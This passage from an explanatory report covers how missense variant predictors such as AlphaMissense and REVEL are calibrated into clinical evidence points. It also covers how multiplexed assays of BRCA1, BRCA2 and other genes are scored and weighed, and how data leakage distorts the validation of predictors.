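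To find the likelihood ratio for a particular score, Pejaver and colleagues assembled 11,834 rare missense variants from ClinVar that experts had classified as pathogenic, likely pathogenic, benign or likely benign. They left out variants with conflicting classifications or no review details, and those known to be in the predictors' training data. They then slid a narrow window along the scores, requiring it to contain at least 100 of the ClinVar variants and at least 3% of the scored gnomAD variants at each position.

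Suppose a set has equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants, and a window around some score contains 60 pathogenic and 40 benign ones. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. With prior odds of 0.046, the probability that a new variant with this score is pathogenic is only 6.5%, so the score doesn't count even as supporting evidence. The window would need at least 71 pathogenic variants out of 100 to reach that level.

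A ratio calculated from a hundred variants can be misleading by chance, so the team resampled the ClinVar variants 10,000 times and used the conservative bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Each threshold is the lowest score at and above which this bound always meets the required ratio. The team rejected the simpler method of calculating one ratio for all variants above a cutoff, because it would give a borderline variant the average strength of the extreme ones.

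The team tested 13 predictors, and four of them (BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4) reached strong evidence for pathogenicity. When they applied the thresholds to 9,114 variants that had entered ClinVar later, all the ratios were at least as high as required except PhyloP's at the moderate level, which fell slightly short.

Developers' default cutoffs did much worse. CADD, a widely used predictor, had a default cutoff of 20 for damaging variants. The likelihood ratio at that score was 0.157, so the score was about six times as common among benign variants as among pathogenic ones. The default cutoffs for SIFT and PolyPhen-2 also failed to reach supporting strength, as did every combination of the three programs at their defaults. Laboratories that had applied the 2015 rule using these cutoffs were therefore counting predictions as supporting evidence when they were too weak to qualify.

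Pejaver and colleagues recommend that a laboratory use a single predictor and choose it before seeing any scores, because reporting the most alarming of several scores would overstate the evidence. They also cap the combined strength of PP3 (evidence from predictors) and PM1 (evidence from the variant's location in a critical part of the protein) at "strong", because predictors already take that location into account.

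### AlphaMissense's thresholds in the clinic

Bergquist and colleagues applied the same method and data to AlphaMissense. The table compares their thresholds with the developers' labels. The 2015 guidelines have no level worth 3 points, but the planned new edition will have one.

| Score | Developers' label | Clinical evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 0.990 or more | Likely pathogenic | Strong, for pathogenic | +4 |
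| 0.972–0.989 | Likely pathogenic | Between moderate and strong | +3 |
| 0.906–0.971 | Likely pathogenic | Moderate | +2 |
| 0.792–0.905 | Likely pathogenic | Supporting | +1 |
| 0.565–0.791 | Likely pathogenic | None | 0 |
| 0.340–0.564 | Ambiguous | None | 0 |
| 0.170–0.339 | Likely benign | None | 0 |
| 0.100–0.169 | Likely benign | Supporting, for benign | −1 |
| 0.071–0.099 | Likely benign | Moderate | −2 |
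| 0.070 or less | Likely benign | Between moderate and strong | −3 |

A variant that scores 0.6 is "likely pathogenic" in the AlphaMissense catalogue, but the score adds no points to its clinical classification. If the laboratory has one strong and one supporting piece of evidence from other sources, the total is 5 points. The variant then has about a 79% probability of being pathogenic and is classified as being of uncertain significance. If the analyst counted the catalogue's label as supporting evidence, the total would be 6, and the patient would get a report of a likely pathogenic variant. A score of 0.8 would have justified the extra point.

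The cutoff's 90% precision on ClinVar is consistent with the calibration. ClinVar has a higher base rate, and the 90% is an average over all variants above 0.564, including those that score 0.99, so it doesn't apply to variants just above the cutoff.

The two sets of labels often disagree. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* compared them for 5,845 variants. Under the ACMG rules, 4,085 of these were of uncertain significance. AlphaMissense classed only 403 of those 4,085 as ambiguous and the other 90% as pathogenic or benign.

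Bergquist and colleagues object to the statement that AlphaMissense classifies 32% of all missense variants as likely pathogenic. Clinical geneticists call a variant "likely pathogenic" when several kinds of evidence together put the probability that it causes disease at 90% or more. Even AlphaMissense's highest scores count for only 4 points of evidence, which correspond to a probability of about 61% without other evidence. DeepMind used the term for the result of a single test, and a doctor could easily read it as a diagnosis.

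The calibrated thresholds are more selective. They assign evidence for pathogenicity to 12.5% of the gnomAD variants, compared with 13.3% for REVEL, an older predictor. If only 4.41% of these variants are pathogenic, at least about two-thirds of that 12.5% must be harmless. This is consistent with the calibration, because supporting evidence raises the probability of pathogenicity only to about 10%. AlphaMissense did better than the older predictors in the strong-evidence range, but few variants fell there, and Bergquist and colleagues describe the overall improvement as modest at best.

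### How many variants reach each level

After ClinGen issued its recommendations in 2022, users worried that too many variants would have strong computational evidence. Stenton, Pejaver and colleagues counted such variants in the genomes of 300 people with suspected rare diseases (*Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations*, 2024). The median patient had about 8,800 missense variants. About 320 of these were rare, and about 75 of the rare ones were in genes already linked to disease.

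The table gives the medians for those 75 or so variants. The ranges cover BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4.

| Computer evidence | Variants per patient |
|---|---:|
| Strong, for pathogenic | 1 |
| Moderate, for pathogenic | 3–5 |
| Supporting, for pathogenic | 3–5 |
| None | 17.5–19 |
| Any strength, for benign | 41–49 |

Results were similar for AlphaMissense, using a preliminary calibration. An analyst can review one strong variant and a handful of moderate ones by hand, so the worry seems unfounded. A strong score also doesn't make a variant likely pathogenic without other evidence, and the variant remains of uncertain significance.

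A variant can also have a high score without explaining the patient's illness. Stenton and colleagues found that patients had an average of 2.6 to 4.1 variants with moderate or strong evidence in genes for recessive diseases, where a person usually needs two damaged copies to become ill. The average was 0.7 to 1.0 in genes where one damaged copy is enough. Many of the patients probably carry the variants in the recessive-disease genes without being made ill by them.

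The thresholds apply only to genes already linked to disease. When the researchers applied them to every gene, 2.6 times as many variants reached the strong level. The researchers estimated a prior of about 1% for the whole genome, at which a likelihood ratio of 33.5 gives a probability of only 25%, compared with 61% in disease genes. A researcher who used the clinical labels to search the whole genome for new disease genes would therefore overestimate the evidence.

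### One threshold for every gene?

ClinGen's calibrations pool variants from all disease genes, so a given score counts as the same evidence in every gene. Chen and colleagues, several of whom also worked on those calibrations, estimated the prior probability that a variant is pathogenic separately for 648 genes. These priors ranged from almost 0 to 32%, with a median of 5%. The difference in priors can matter more than the score. Supporting evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.41 raises the probability to 38% in a gene with a prior of 20%, but only to 2.4% in a gene with a prior of 1%.

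Calibrating each gene separately could solve this, but most genes have too few variants of known class to fill even one of the windows that Pejaver and colleagues used. The software *acmgscaler* (Badonyi and Marsh, 2025) needs only 10 pathogenic and 10 benign variants. It replaces each known variant's score with a small bell-shaped curve and adds up the curves separately for each group. The likelihood ratio at any score is the ratio of the two totals. The program repeats this for 1,000 resampled sets of variants and adjusts the results so that a score predicting more harm never gets a lower ratio.

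They compared their AlphaMissense thresholds for seven genes with ClinGen's. No score counted as strong evidence for pathogenicity in *MSH2*, which is linked to inherited cancer, or *PRKN*, which is linked to Parkinson's disease, but some scores in the breast cancer gene *BRCA1* counted as very strong evidence. Wherever both methods gave a threshold for benign evidence, ClinGen's was stricter, so gene-specific thresholds would allow laboratories to classify more variants as benign.

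The program's confidence limits cover less uncertainty than they appear to. They show how much the median ratio would vary if the program ran again with different random resamples of the same variants, but not how much it might change with a different set of known variants. Badonyi and Marsh tested the effect of using different variants by repeatedly calibrating on 10 variants per class from each of 187 genes and checking the thresholds on the remaining variants. The evidence was usually at least as strong as the program had estimated, although the very strong level was less reliable.

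Chen and colleagues tried 11 calibration methods on each gene and used simulations to choose the most accurate. The calibration succeeded for 132 genes, about 3% of those linked to disease. For *MSH2*, ClinGen's thresholds for REVEL gave evidence in the right direction for 53% of the variants of known class, compared with 93% for the thresholds calibrated to that gene.

For other genes, they pooled variants from protein domains in which a predictor's scores have a similar distribution. For example, the protein from *COL12A1* has collagen domains, where REVEL gives mostly high scores, and fibronectin domains, where it gives mostly low ones. A single threshold treats a high score as equally informative in both, whereas the new method puts the two kinds of domain in different groups. This grouping provides thresholds for over 2,600 more genes.

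These methods are hard to test because experts often consider computer predictions when they classify the variants later used for testing. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for variants that ClinGen's experts could have classified without any predictions. For REVEL, the gene-specific thresholds agreed with the experts at least as often as the genome-wide ones in 12 of 16 genes. The domain-based thresholds did better than the genome-wide ones in only 7 of 14. Pooling by domain also weakened REVEL's evidence for many variants already known to be pathogenic, and the share of these with strong evidence fell by 27 percentage points.

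For AlphaMissense, the evidence for gene-specific thresholds is weaker. Gene-specific thresholds matched the expected likelihood ratios as well as or better than ClinGen's in 64 of 98 genes, which could be due to chance. A laboratory that specialises in a well-studied gene has good reason to use a calibration for that gene, but ClinGen's thresholds remain a reasonable default elsewhere. Pejaver and colleagues themselves endorsed gene-specific thresholds where enough data exist.

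Calibration changes how much weight a score gets but can't correct a predictor that ranks variants in the wrong order. *Making sense of missense* describes this problem in *CPA1*, a gene linked to inflammation of the pancreas. The variants that cause the disease give the protein a harmful new effect, while those that only stop it working are usually harmless. AlphaMissense often scored these loss-of-function variants as pathogenic. The scores may correctly reflect damage to the protein, but a doctor needs to know whether a variant causes disease.

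A predictor can have such failures and still perform well on average. *Analysis of AlphaMissense data in different protein groups and structural context* found that AlphaMissense performed consistently across broad groups of proteins, except where the test data were sparse or poor. For *BMPR2*, a gene linked to high blood pressure in the lungs, its classifications matched those of a ClinGen expert panel on 12 of 15 variants, while REVEL, CADD and BayesDel each matched on five. Fifteen variants are too few to rank the predictors with much confidence, but they show that AlphaMissense can be the best choice for one gene and a poor one for another.

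### Ancestry

Most people in the large sequencing databases have European ancestry, so a harmless variant found mainly in a less-studied population is more likely to be missing from them. AlphaMissense's training treated missing variants as pathogenic, which could bias its scores against patients from those populations, although structural and evolutionary information may compensate.

The choice of frequency measure can add to the problem. Pejaver and colleagues defined a rare variant as one with a frequency below 1% across all of gnomAD. By that definition, a variant with a frequency of 5% in a population that makes up a tenth of the database would count as rare if it didn't occur elsewhere, because its overall frequency would be 0.5%. Stenton and colleagues avoided this by also requiring a low frequency in each major population. Even so, the number of rare missense variants in disease genes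 ranged from 53 to 186 per patient, and patients with more apparently rare variants have more chances of a false alarm. Ancestry probably explains part of that range, since frequency filters miss variants that are common only in populations few researchers have sequenced.

Neither ClinGen calibration gives separate thresholds for different ancestries. Calculating them would require enough classified variants from each population, and the populations most at risk of bias have the fewest.

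### Newer predictors

More than 400 variant predictors exist, but ClinGen's two calibration studies give usable thresholds for only 16. The 16 don't include popEVE, a 2025 successor to EVE that uses human population data to make scores comparable between genes. Any calibration of popEVE would have to deal with possible double counting, because laboratories already count a variant's frequency as separate evidence. Bergquist and colleagues excluded predictors that rely heavily on frequency for this reason.

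AlphaGenome, also from DeepMind, isn't among the 16 either. It predicts how a DNA change, including one outside the protein-coding parts of genes, affects gene activity and how cells process a gene's RNA. Laboratories can't apply the missense thresholds to its predictions. Pejaver and colleagues' method works in principle for any type of variant, but researchers would need a new set of classified variants and a new prior. Until somebody does this work, laboratories have no calibrated way to turn an AlphaGenome prediction into points.

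Some developers now calibrate their own predictors. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* (Kayaalp, Çil and colleagues, 2026) describes FuncVEP, which was trained on laboratory measurements of variants instead of clinical labels or population frequencies. Geno'X's digest of the paper, *Missense variant interpretation* (2026), reports that FuncVEP outperformed 48 other predictors and raised accuracy on clinical test sets from 90.1% to 92.4%.

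FuncVEP's developers converted its scores to PP3 and BP4 evidence, but they used the older prior of 10%. "Strong" evidence from FuncVEP therefore requires a likelihood ratio of only 18.7. At ClinGen's prior of 4.41%, that gives a 46% probability that a variant is pathogenic, compared with 61% for strong evidence from AlphaMissense. The developers compared the two tools fairly, because they recalibrated AlphaMissense in the same way, but a laboratory shouldn't treat FuncVEP's labels as equivalent to ClinGen's.

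### The next version of the guidelines

ACMG and AMP are preparing a new standard with ClinGen and the College of American Pathologists. According to ACMG (2025), version 4.0 keeps the five classes but uses points throughout. It was expected in 2024, according to *Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*, a planning note for the variant-interpretation program ELLA. But ClinGen opened the third phase of its pilot on 14 July 2026, according to its *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026), and no final version appears to have followed. On the pilot calculator, ClinGen calls the standard a draft and says the tool is not for clinical use.

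The draft replaces codes such as PP3 with more descriptive ones and splits the "uncertain significance" category into three levels. It also seems to group predictions with laboratory measurements of the protein and limit their combined points, which would reduce double counting.

*Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, by Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues, describes an earlier pilot in which an average of 26 curators classified each of 30 variants. For 28 of the variants, more than 90% of the curators agreed on one of three categories: pathogenic or likely pathogenic, uncertain, or benign or likely benign. The draft standards are therefore fairly easy to apply consistently, although curators can agree and still be wrong.

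For two of the missense variants, predictions were the only data about the variant's effect. One of the two was classified as likely pathogenic, with 8 points. Since AlphaMissense and the other calibrated predictors give at most 4, the rest probably came from other information in the case, such as known pathogenic variants at the same position.

The other variant reached likely benign with a single negative point. All 26 classifications agreed, but 42% of the curators disagreed with the result the rules gave. They may have objected more to the single point than to its source, because the same share disagreed about a variant that reached likely benign on one point of population data. The 2015 rules require at least two supporting criteria for that class. If the final standard keeps the lower requirement, a computer prediction alone could move a variant from uncertain to likely benign. This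 has some statistical support, since supporting benign evidence at the 4.41% prior leaves less than a 2% chance that the variant is pathogenic.

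## Variant effects: laboratory assays of thousands of variants at once

Laboratory measurements can add to the evidence from predictors. Researchers used to test a few variants at a time, as they did with the 37 IRF6 variants in zebrafish. A multiplexed assay measures thousands at once, including variants that nobody has yet found in a patient.

### From a library of variants to a score

The review *Variant scoring tools for deep mutational scanning*, whose title uses another common name for the method, divides a typical experiment into four steps. Researchers first make a library, a mixture of DNA molecules that together contain every variant they want to test. They put the library into cells so that each cell gets one variant. They then apply a selection, usually by growing the cells under conditions where they need the gene's protein to survive. Finally, they sequence the DNA from before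 and after the selection, count how often each variant appears, and turn the counts into scores.

The basic enrichment score is

score = log₂ [ (c_after / N_after) / (c_before / N_before) ],

where c is the number of times the sequencer read the variant and N is the total number of reads. In the hypothetical example below, there were 1 million reads before selection and 2 million after it.

| Variant | Reads before | Reads after | Change in share | Score |
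|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 400 | 800 | none | 0 |
| B | 400 | 400 | halved | −1 |
| C | 400 | 100 | fell to an eighth | −3 |

Cells with variant A grew as well as the average cell, and most cells with variant C died or stopped dividing. Researchers usually shift the scale so that variants known to have no effect on the protein score 0.

Small counts make the scores unreliable. A harmless variant with 10 reads before selection and 20 after would score 0, but chance could easily have made the first count 6 or 14, which would change the score to 0.7 or −0.5. Programs such as DiMSum (Faure, Schmiedel and colleagues, 2020) therefore estimate an error for each score.

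Assays can select cells by traits other than survival. In VAMP-seq, researchers attach a fluorescent protein to each variant and sort the cells by brightness, which shows how much of the variant protein each cell contains. Assays can also use systems simpler than human cells. *A statistical framework for analyzing deep mutational scanning data* lists bacteria, yeast and viruses that infect bacteria among the systems in use.

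### Saturation genome editing of BRCA1

Harmful variants in the gene *BRCA1* greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and a woman who has one may choose preventive surgery. Findlay, Daza and colleagues (2018), in *Accurate classification of BRCA1 variants with saturation genome editing*, tested nearly every possible single-letter DNA change in 13 of the gene's exons (the stretches that carry the instructions for the protein). These exons encode the two parts of the protein that matter most for preventing tumours.

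They used HAP1, a human cell line with only one copy of each chromosome, so no healthy second copy could hide a variant's effect. HAP1 cells need *BRCA1* to repair their DNA and die without it. For each exon, the team gave 20 million cells the DNA-cutting enzyme Cas9 and a library of repair templates, each with one change. Cells that repaired the cut by copying a template then carried its variant at the normal place in the chromosome. The team sequenced the exon after 5 and 11 days. Each variant's score compares its share on day 11 with its share in the original library, corrected for positions that are easier or harder to edit.

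The experiment scored 3,893 variants, 96.5% of those possible in the targeted regions. Most scores fell into two groups. All 138 nonsense variants, which cut the protein short, scored below −1.25, while 98.7% of the variants that should leave the protein unchanged scored above it. A statistical model labelled 72.5% of all variants functional, 21.1% non-functional and 6.4% intermediate.

Of 169 variants that ClinVar listed as pathogenic, 162 were non-functional in the assay and two were functional. Of 22 listed as benign, 20 were functional and one was non-functional. The rest were intermediate. Findlay and colleagues suggest that ClinVar may be wrong about the three clear disagreements. They also checked the scores against a database of women over 70 who had never had breast or ovarian cancer. Of the 39 assayed variants found in these women, only one was non-functional.

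Another 378 of the variants had no clear classification in ClinVar, because laboratories had either called them uncertain or disagreed about them. The assay put 91% of these in the functional or non-functional group. A quarter of the 256 uncertain variants were non-functional.

Editing the chromosome also let the team detect variants that disrupt splicing, the process in which a cell cuts the unneeded stretches out of a gene's RNA and joins the rest. They sequenced the cells' RNA and found that 11% of the non-functional missense variants reduced the amount of the gene's RNA by at least 75%. These variants probably do harm by disrupting splicing rather than by changing an amino acid, so a predictor that considers only the amino acid cannot detect the effect.

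### Two maps of BRCA2

In January 2025 two groups published maps of the same region of *BRCA2*, another gene in which harmful variants cause breast and ovarian cancer. The region binds DNA and contains nearly all the gene's known pathogenic missense variants. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used HAP1 cells in *Functional evaluation and clinical classification of BRCA2 variants*. Sahu and colleagues (2025) used mouse embryonic stem cells carrying the human gene in *Saturation genome editing-based clinical classification of BRCA2 variants*. In the table, sensitivity (recall) is the share of known pathogenic missense variants that the assay called pathogenic, and specificity is the share of known benign ones that it did not call pathogenic.

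| | Huang and colleagues | Sahu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Human, one copy of each chromosome | Mouse embryonic stem cells |
| Variants scored | 6,959 | 6,551 |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 89% |
| Specificity | 95% | 93% |
| Variants classified after adding other evidence | 91% | 89% |

These maps have already changed patients' results. Ambry Genetics, a testing company that took part in the HAP1 study, reports in *From Research to Reclass* that the study led it to downgrade 521 *BRCA2* variants, affecting more than 4,200 patients.

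Even with a specificity of 95%, about a third of the variants that the assay flags as pathogenic may be flagged wrongly. Huang and colleagues compared their results with an older DNA repair test that examines variants one at a time. Their assay flagged 113 of the 122 variants that were abnormal in the older test and 14 of the 295 that were normal. Across the whole map, it flagged 611 of 4,583 missense variants. If the same error rates applied to all 4,583, about 415 of the flags would be right and 196 wrong, a precision of 68%. This is only a rough estimate because the older test also makes mistakes.

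Data on cancer risk also suggest that many of the flagged missense variants are harmless. In studies of the general population, the odds of having a flagged missense variant were 1.9 times as high among women with breast cancer as among women without it. For nonsense variants, the ratio was 6.2. The lower ratio for missense variants could also arise if some of them only partly disable the protein. For missense variants that the assay gave at least a 99% probability of being pathogenic, the ratio was 4.2.

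The two maps also differ for some variants. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical variant interpretation comparing two saturation genome editing-based functional studies for BRCA2*, found different results for 1,052 of the 6,208 variants they compared, or 16.9%. They then searched 24 years of patient records from a hospital in Seoul for the variants with different results and found 13. Eight were classified as pathogenic in one assay and benign in the other, and the remaining five had an uncertain result in one of the assays.

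Neither assay was always right. One of the 13 variants, a nonsense variant found in nine patients, is clearly pathogenic. The HAP1 assay gave strong evidence that it was harmful, but the mouse-cell assay gave strong evidence that it was harmless. Another, which disrupts splicing, is also pathogenic, but only the mouse-cell assay classified it correctly. The HAP1 assay contradicted the clinical classification for two of the 13 variants and the mouse-cell assay for three, too small a difference to show which is better. Where the assays agreed, Shin and colleagues could reclassify 27 of 29 uncertain variants, 24 of them as likely benign.

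Members of both original teams responded by combining their data. Hu, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Combining multiplexed assays of variant effect for enhanced BRCA2 variant classification*, fed the raw scores for 6,383 variants into one statistical model. On 158 missense variants with known classifications, the model made one error, compared with six when they kept only the results on which the two studies agreed. The model also classified 77% of the variants on which the studies had disagreed. The clinical rules classified 2.8% of the missense variants without assay data and 90.3% with the combined data.

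Counting only one error makes the combined map look slightly better than it is. Across the full map, 45 variants had results that conflicted with ClinVar or the older DNA repair test, and Hu and colleagues left these as uncertain. Combining the data also can't correct errors that both cell types share.

### OddsPath: from an assay result to clinical evidence

Clinical laboratories record abnormal assay results under the code PS3 and normal ones under BS3. The 2015 guidelines counted either as strong evidence if the assay was "well-established", but gave little guidance on what that meant. Brnich, Abou Tayoun and colleagues (2019), in *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion*, proposed that an assay should start with no weight and earn it through tests on control variants, whose classification is already known. They measure its performance by the odds of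 pathogenicity, or OddsPath:

OddsPath = [P₂ × (1 − P₁)] / [(1 − P₂) × P₁].

P₁ is the share of pathogenic variants among all the controls. P₂ is their share among the controls with a particular result, such as "abnormal".

Suppose a laboratory tests 10 pathogenic and 10 benign controls. The assay calls all 10 pathogenic variants abnormal, but also one of the benign ones. P₁ is 10/20, or 0.5, and P₂ is 10/11, or about 0.91:

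OddsPath = (10/11 × 1/2) / (1/11 × 1/2) = 10.

This is the same as the likelihood ratio used for predictors, because an abnormal result is 10 times as common among the pathogenic controls (100%) as among the benign ones (10%). Brnich and colleagues use the older thresholds, based on a prior of 10%. An OddsPath of 10 is above the 4.3 needed for moderate evidence but below the 18.7 needed for strong, so an abnormal result in this assay is worth 2 points. (A predictor needs a ratio of 33.5 to count as strong, because ClinGen's thresholds for predictors use the lower prior.)

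If the assay had made no mistakes, P₂ would have been 1 and the formula would have divided by zero. Brnich and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary misclassified variant, because the next variant tested might be misclassified. A perfect result on 10 benign controls then also gives an OddsPath of 10. In general, a perfect assay can score no higher than the number of benign controls. *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants* reports an assay that correctly sorted 14 pathogenic and nine benign controls, for an OddsPath of 9. It would have needed at least 19 of each to provide strong evidence. For many genes, nobody knows of 19 benign missense variants, so even an excellent assay can't provide it.

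The ClinVar results for *BRCA1* show how much can depend on one control. An abnormal result occurred for 162 of 169 pathogenic variants and one of 22 benign ones, which gives an OddsPath of 21, enough for strong evidence. A second error among the benign variants would have halved it to 10.5. (Adding the "likely pathogenic" and "likely benign" variants makes the estimate more secure. Findlay and colleagues' sensitivity of 96.7% and specificity of 98.2% on that larger set give an OddsPath of about 54.)

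Brnich and colleagues also require that experts classified the controls without using functional data, since otherwise the assay would help to confirm itself. If two equally well-tested assays conflict, a laboratory should use neither. They don't allow an assay's result to classify a variant as pathogenic without another type of evidence, however high the assay's OddsPath. Huang and colleagues followed this principle by capping their assay's contribution at 4 points. Of the 611 missense variants that their assay flagged, at most 261 were classified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, so the cap probably kept many false alarms out of patients' reports.

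### Newer calibration methods

OddsPath gives every abnormal variant the same weight, whether its score is extreme or barely past the cutoff. The statistical model that Huang and colleagues used avoids this by calculating a separate probability for each variant. A more general method, ExCALIBR, does this for any gene with enough data. It comes from the group that published *Gene-based calibration of high-throughput functional assays for clinical variant classification* (Zeiberg, Tejura and colleagues, 2025). ExCALIBR fits curves to the scores of four groups: pathogenic variants, benign variants, variants that don't change the protein, and variants from the general population. It also uses the population data to estimate how common pathogenic variants are in that gene. It then combines the curves with this estimate to calculate how likely a variant with a given score is to be pathogenic.

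*A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* applied ExCALIBR to 37 genes. ExCALIBR's evidence agreed with ClinVar for 97.9% of control variants, compared with 93.6% for the assays' original categories. But the share of uncertain variants that got no evidence either way rose from 6.8% to 20.3%.

The same study then combined assay results with predictions from REVEL and ignored all other evidence. This classified 75% of 16,115 uncertain variants in 40 genes, 69% as benign or likely benign and 6% as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. The procedure gave the opposite classification for only 67 (0.66%) of 10,228 variants that ClinVar had already classified. However, 62 of those 67 were pathogenic variants that it called benign, which is the more dangerous mistake for a patient at risk of cancer. The test was also partly circular, because some of ClinVar's classifications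 rely on the same assays and predictors. The error rate was about 2% on 194 variants that experts could classify without using the assays or predictors.

About 5% of the benign classifications depended on a single point from one source. According to the study, relying on evidence this weak would miss around 40% of pathogenic variants, so a laboratory should look for more evidence before reassuring a patient.

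A single calibration may not be enough for a gene that causes more than one disease. Variants in *BAP1* can cause a tendency to develop tumours or Küry-Isidor syndrome, a rare disorder of brain development. In *Phenotype-Specific Recalibration of MAVE Data Enables Repurposing of BAP1 Functional Assays*, Gupta, Balton and colleagues (2026) therefore calibrated the same assay scores once for each disease, using variants known to cause that disease as the pathogenic controls.

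### One function in one kind of cell

An assay measures whatever the selection depends on, which may not be what goes wrong in a patient. VAMP-seq, for example, can't detect a variant that leaves the amount of protein unchanged but stops it working. *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* reports tests of 1,407 variants in 163 genes for changes in the amount of protein, its location in the cell or its binding to other proteins. Only 32% of the known pathogenic variants were abnormal, compared with 9% of the benign ones. Of 30 genes that went through all three tests, 40% had pathogenic variants that showed up in just one test, and a third had none that showed up in any.

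Some variants do harm only in the presence of a normal copy of the gene. *KCNQ1* encodes a channel that helps control the heartbeat. Several copies of the protein join to make one channel, so a faulty copy can disable the normal ones. A cell line with a single copy of the gene would not reveal this. *Mapping the Functional Landscape of KCNQ1 to Define Ion Channel Mechanisms* combined four assays, which measured the channel's function and abundance both with and without a normal copy. Of 191 known pathogenic variants, 109 fell into the group that interferes with the normal protein, but 42 fell into groups that looked normal or overactive.

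Many assays also miss effects on splicing, because they use an artificial copy of the gene with the unneeded stretches already removed, which leaves the cell nothing to splice. The variants that reduced RNA in the *BRCA1* experiment could look harmless in such an assay. Saturation genome editing largely solves this problem, although splicing can differ between HAP1 cells and the tissue where a disease develops. In *Saturation genome editing of BARD1 resolves VUS*, Woo, Casadei and colleagues (2025) measured RNA and cell survival for 8,818 variants in another breast cancer gene. Having both measurements can help show why a variant is harmful.

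Huang and colleagues accept that their assay makes errors, but argue that requiring several kinds of evidence limits their effect. When they applied the full clinical rules to both *BRCA2* maps, only 60 variants, about 1%, received opposite classifications. The assay results also fit evidence from tumours, which usually develop after a cell loses its healthy copy of *BRCA2*. This loss had occurred in 85% of tumours whose variant had strong assay evidence of being pathogenic, compared with 25% of those whose variant had strong assay evidence of being benign. The argument is convincing for *BRCA2*, where researchers know which function matters and can check the assay against two maps and many patients, but few other genes have so much evidence.

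### Ranking predictors against assays

Assays can also provide the ground truth for testing predictors, with less risk of testing them on variants they learned from. ProteinGym is the main public benchmark of this kind. *ProteinGymR* (2026), a Bioconductor package manual, lists 217 assays of 186 proteins and results for 79 models that were not trained on the assays. For each assay, ProteinGym ranks the variants by measured score and by predicted score, then calculates Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and 0 if there is no relationship.

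Many of the models are protein language models, which learn from large collections of natural protein sequences to predict a missing amino acid. According to *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), ProteinGym hides the altered position and has the model estimate how probable each amino acid is there. The variant's score is the log probability of the new amino acid minus that of the original. For strong recent models, the scores have an average correlation of a little over 0.5 with the assay results, and the correlation is higher for assays of protein stability than for assays of binding.

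Benjamin Livesey and Joseph Marsh, at the University of Edinburgh, have run a series of comparisons that concentrate on human disease. *Using deep mutational scanning to benchmark variant effect predictors* (Livesey and Marsh, 2020) compared 46 predictors on 31 assays and found DeepSequence the best. The assays themselves tended to separate pathogenic from benign variants better than the leading predictors did. *Updated benchmarking of variant effect predictors using deep mutational scanning* (Livesey and Marsh, 2023) compared 55 predictors across 26 human proteins and ranked the language model ESM-1v first. This time, some assays identified disease variants extremely well and others poorly.

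The latest edition, Livesey and Marsh's *Variant effect predictor correlation with functional assays* (2025), covers 97 predictors and 36 human proteins. It compares predictors in pairs, so a predictor gains less from leaving difficult variants unscored. Predictors that matched the assays well also tended to classify clinical variants well. This supports using a large set of assays to choose between predictors, even though any single assay may be a poor guide.

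Disagreement between assays limits how high a predictor can score. *Why variant effect predictors and multiplexed assays agree and disagree* found an average correlation of 0.61 between different assays of the same protein, for the 18 proteins that had more than one. If two equally good assays measured the same effect with independent errors, each would correlate with the true effect at about √0.61, or 0.78, and even a perfect predictor would score no higher than that. The average correlation between predictors and assays was 0.43, so noise in the assays explains some of the shortfall but probably not all of it. Predictors correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.84, probably because they rely on much of the same evolutionary information.

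In the *BRCA2* map, AlphaMissense's standard cutoff labelled 74% of the missense variants that were abnormal in the HAP1 assay as likely pathogenic, along with 16% of those that were normal. This comparison isn't fully independent, because Huang and colleagues had assumed in advance that 20% of variants were pathogenic, a figure they took from AlphaMissense's predictions for the region. The assay then flagged 13% of the missense variants.

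### How much the assays cover

MaveDB, the main public database for multiplexed assays, held over 7 million measurements when *MaveDB 2024* was published. That number overstates its coverage of human variants, because it includes repeated measurements of the same variant and measurements of proteins from other species. *Mapping MAVE data for use in human genomics applications* matched about 2.5 million variants in the database to human reference sequences. Even if these were all distinct missense variants on AlphaMissense's list, they would make up only about 3.5% of the 71 million variants listed.

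Clinical laboratories can use only a much smaller part of this coverage. The 40 genes in *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* are about 1% of those linked to disease. The study assembled measurements for 255,354 variants in these genes, but only about 37% have an AlphaMissense score, mostly because the others require changing more than one DNA letter. That leaves roughly 94,000 variants, or 0.13% of the AlphaMissense release.

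Within those genes, however, the assays cover nearly every variant a patient might have, whatever their ancestry. The study found that 90,530 possible missense variants in the 40 genes were in neither ClinVar nor gnomAD, and that assay results and predictions were already enough to classify 62% of them.

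## Data leakage, circular validation and blind tests

Assays are useful for testing variant predictors partly because few predictors were trained on their results. Many other test sets come from the same public archives as the training data. This can cause data leakage, in which information about the test answers reaches a model before the test. The model then does better on the test than it will on new cases, and any cutoff calibrated on that test will be too lenient.

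### Two kinds of circularity in variant prediction

In 2015, Dominik Grimm and colleagues described two forms of leakage that affect variant predictors. In type 1 circularity, the same variant appears in both the training and test data, so a program could classify every such variant correctly by memorizing its training labels. In type 2 circularity, the variants differ but come from the same genes, so a program can do well by learning which genes have mostly harmful variants on record.

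Suppose an archive has 100 classified variants in each of two genes. In gene A, 90 are pathogenic and 10 benign, and in gene B the numbers are reversed. One predictor uses only the gene, so it labels every variant in A pathogenic and every variant in B benign. The other uses the variant itself and is right 80% of the time in both genes. The last column of the table shows both predictors' accuracy on 10 pathogenic and 10 benign variants from each gene.

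| Predictor | All 200 variants | 40 balanced variants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Uses only the gene | 90% | 50% |
| Examines the variant | 80% | 80% |

The worse predictor scores higher on the full set, but it would be useless to a doctor whose patient had a new variant in gene A, because it would call any variant in that gene pathogenic.

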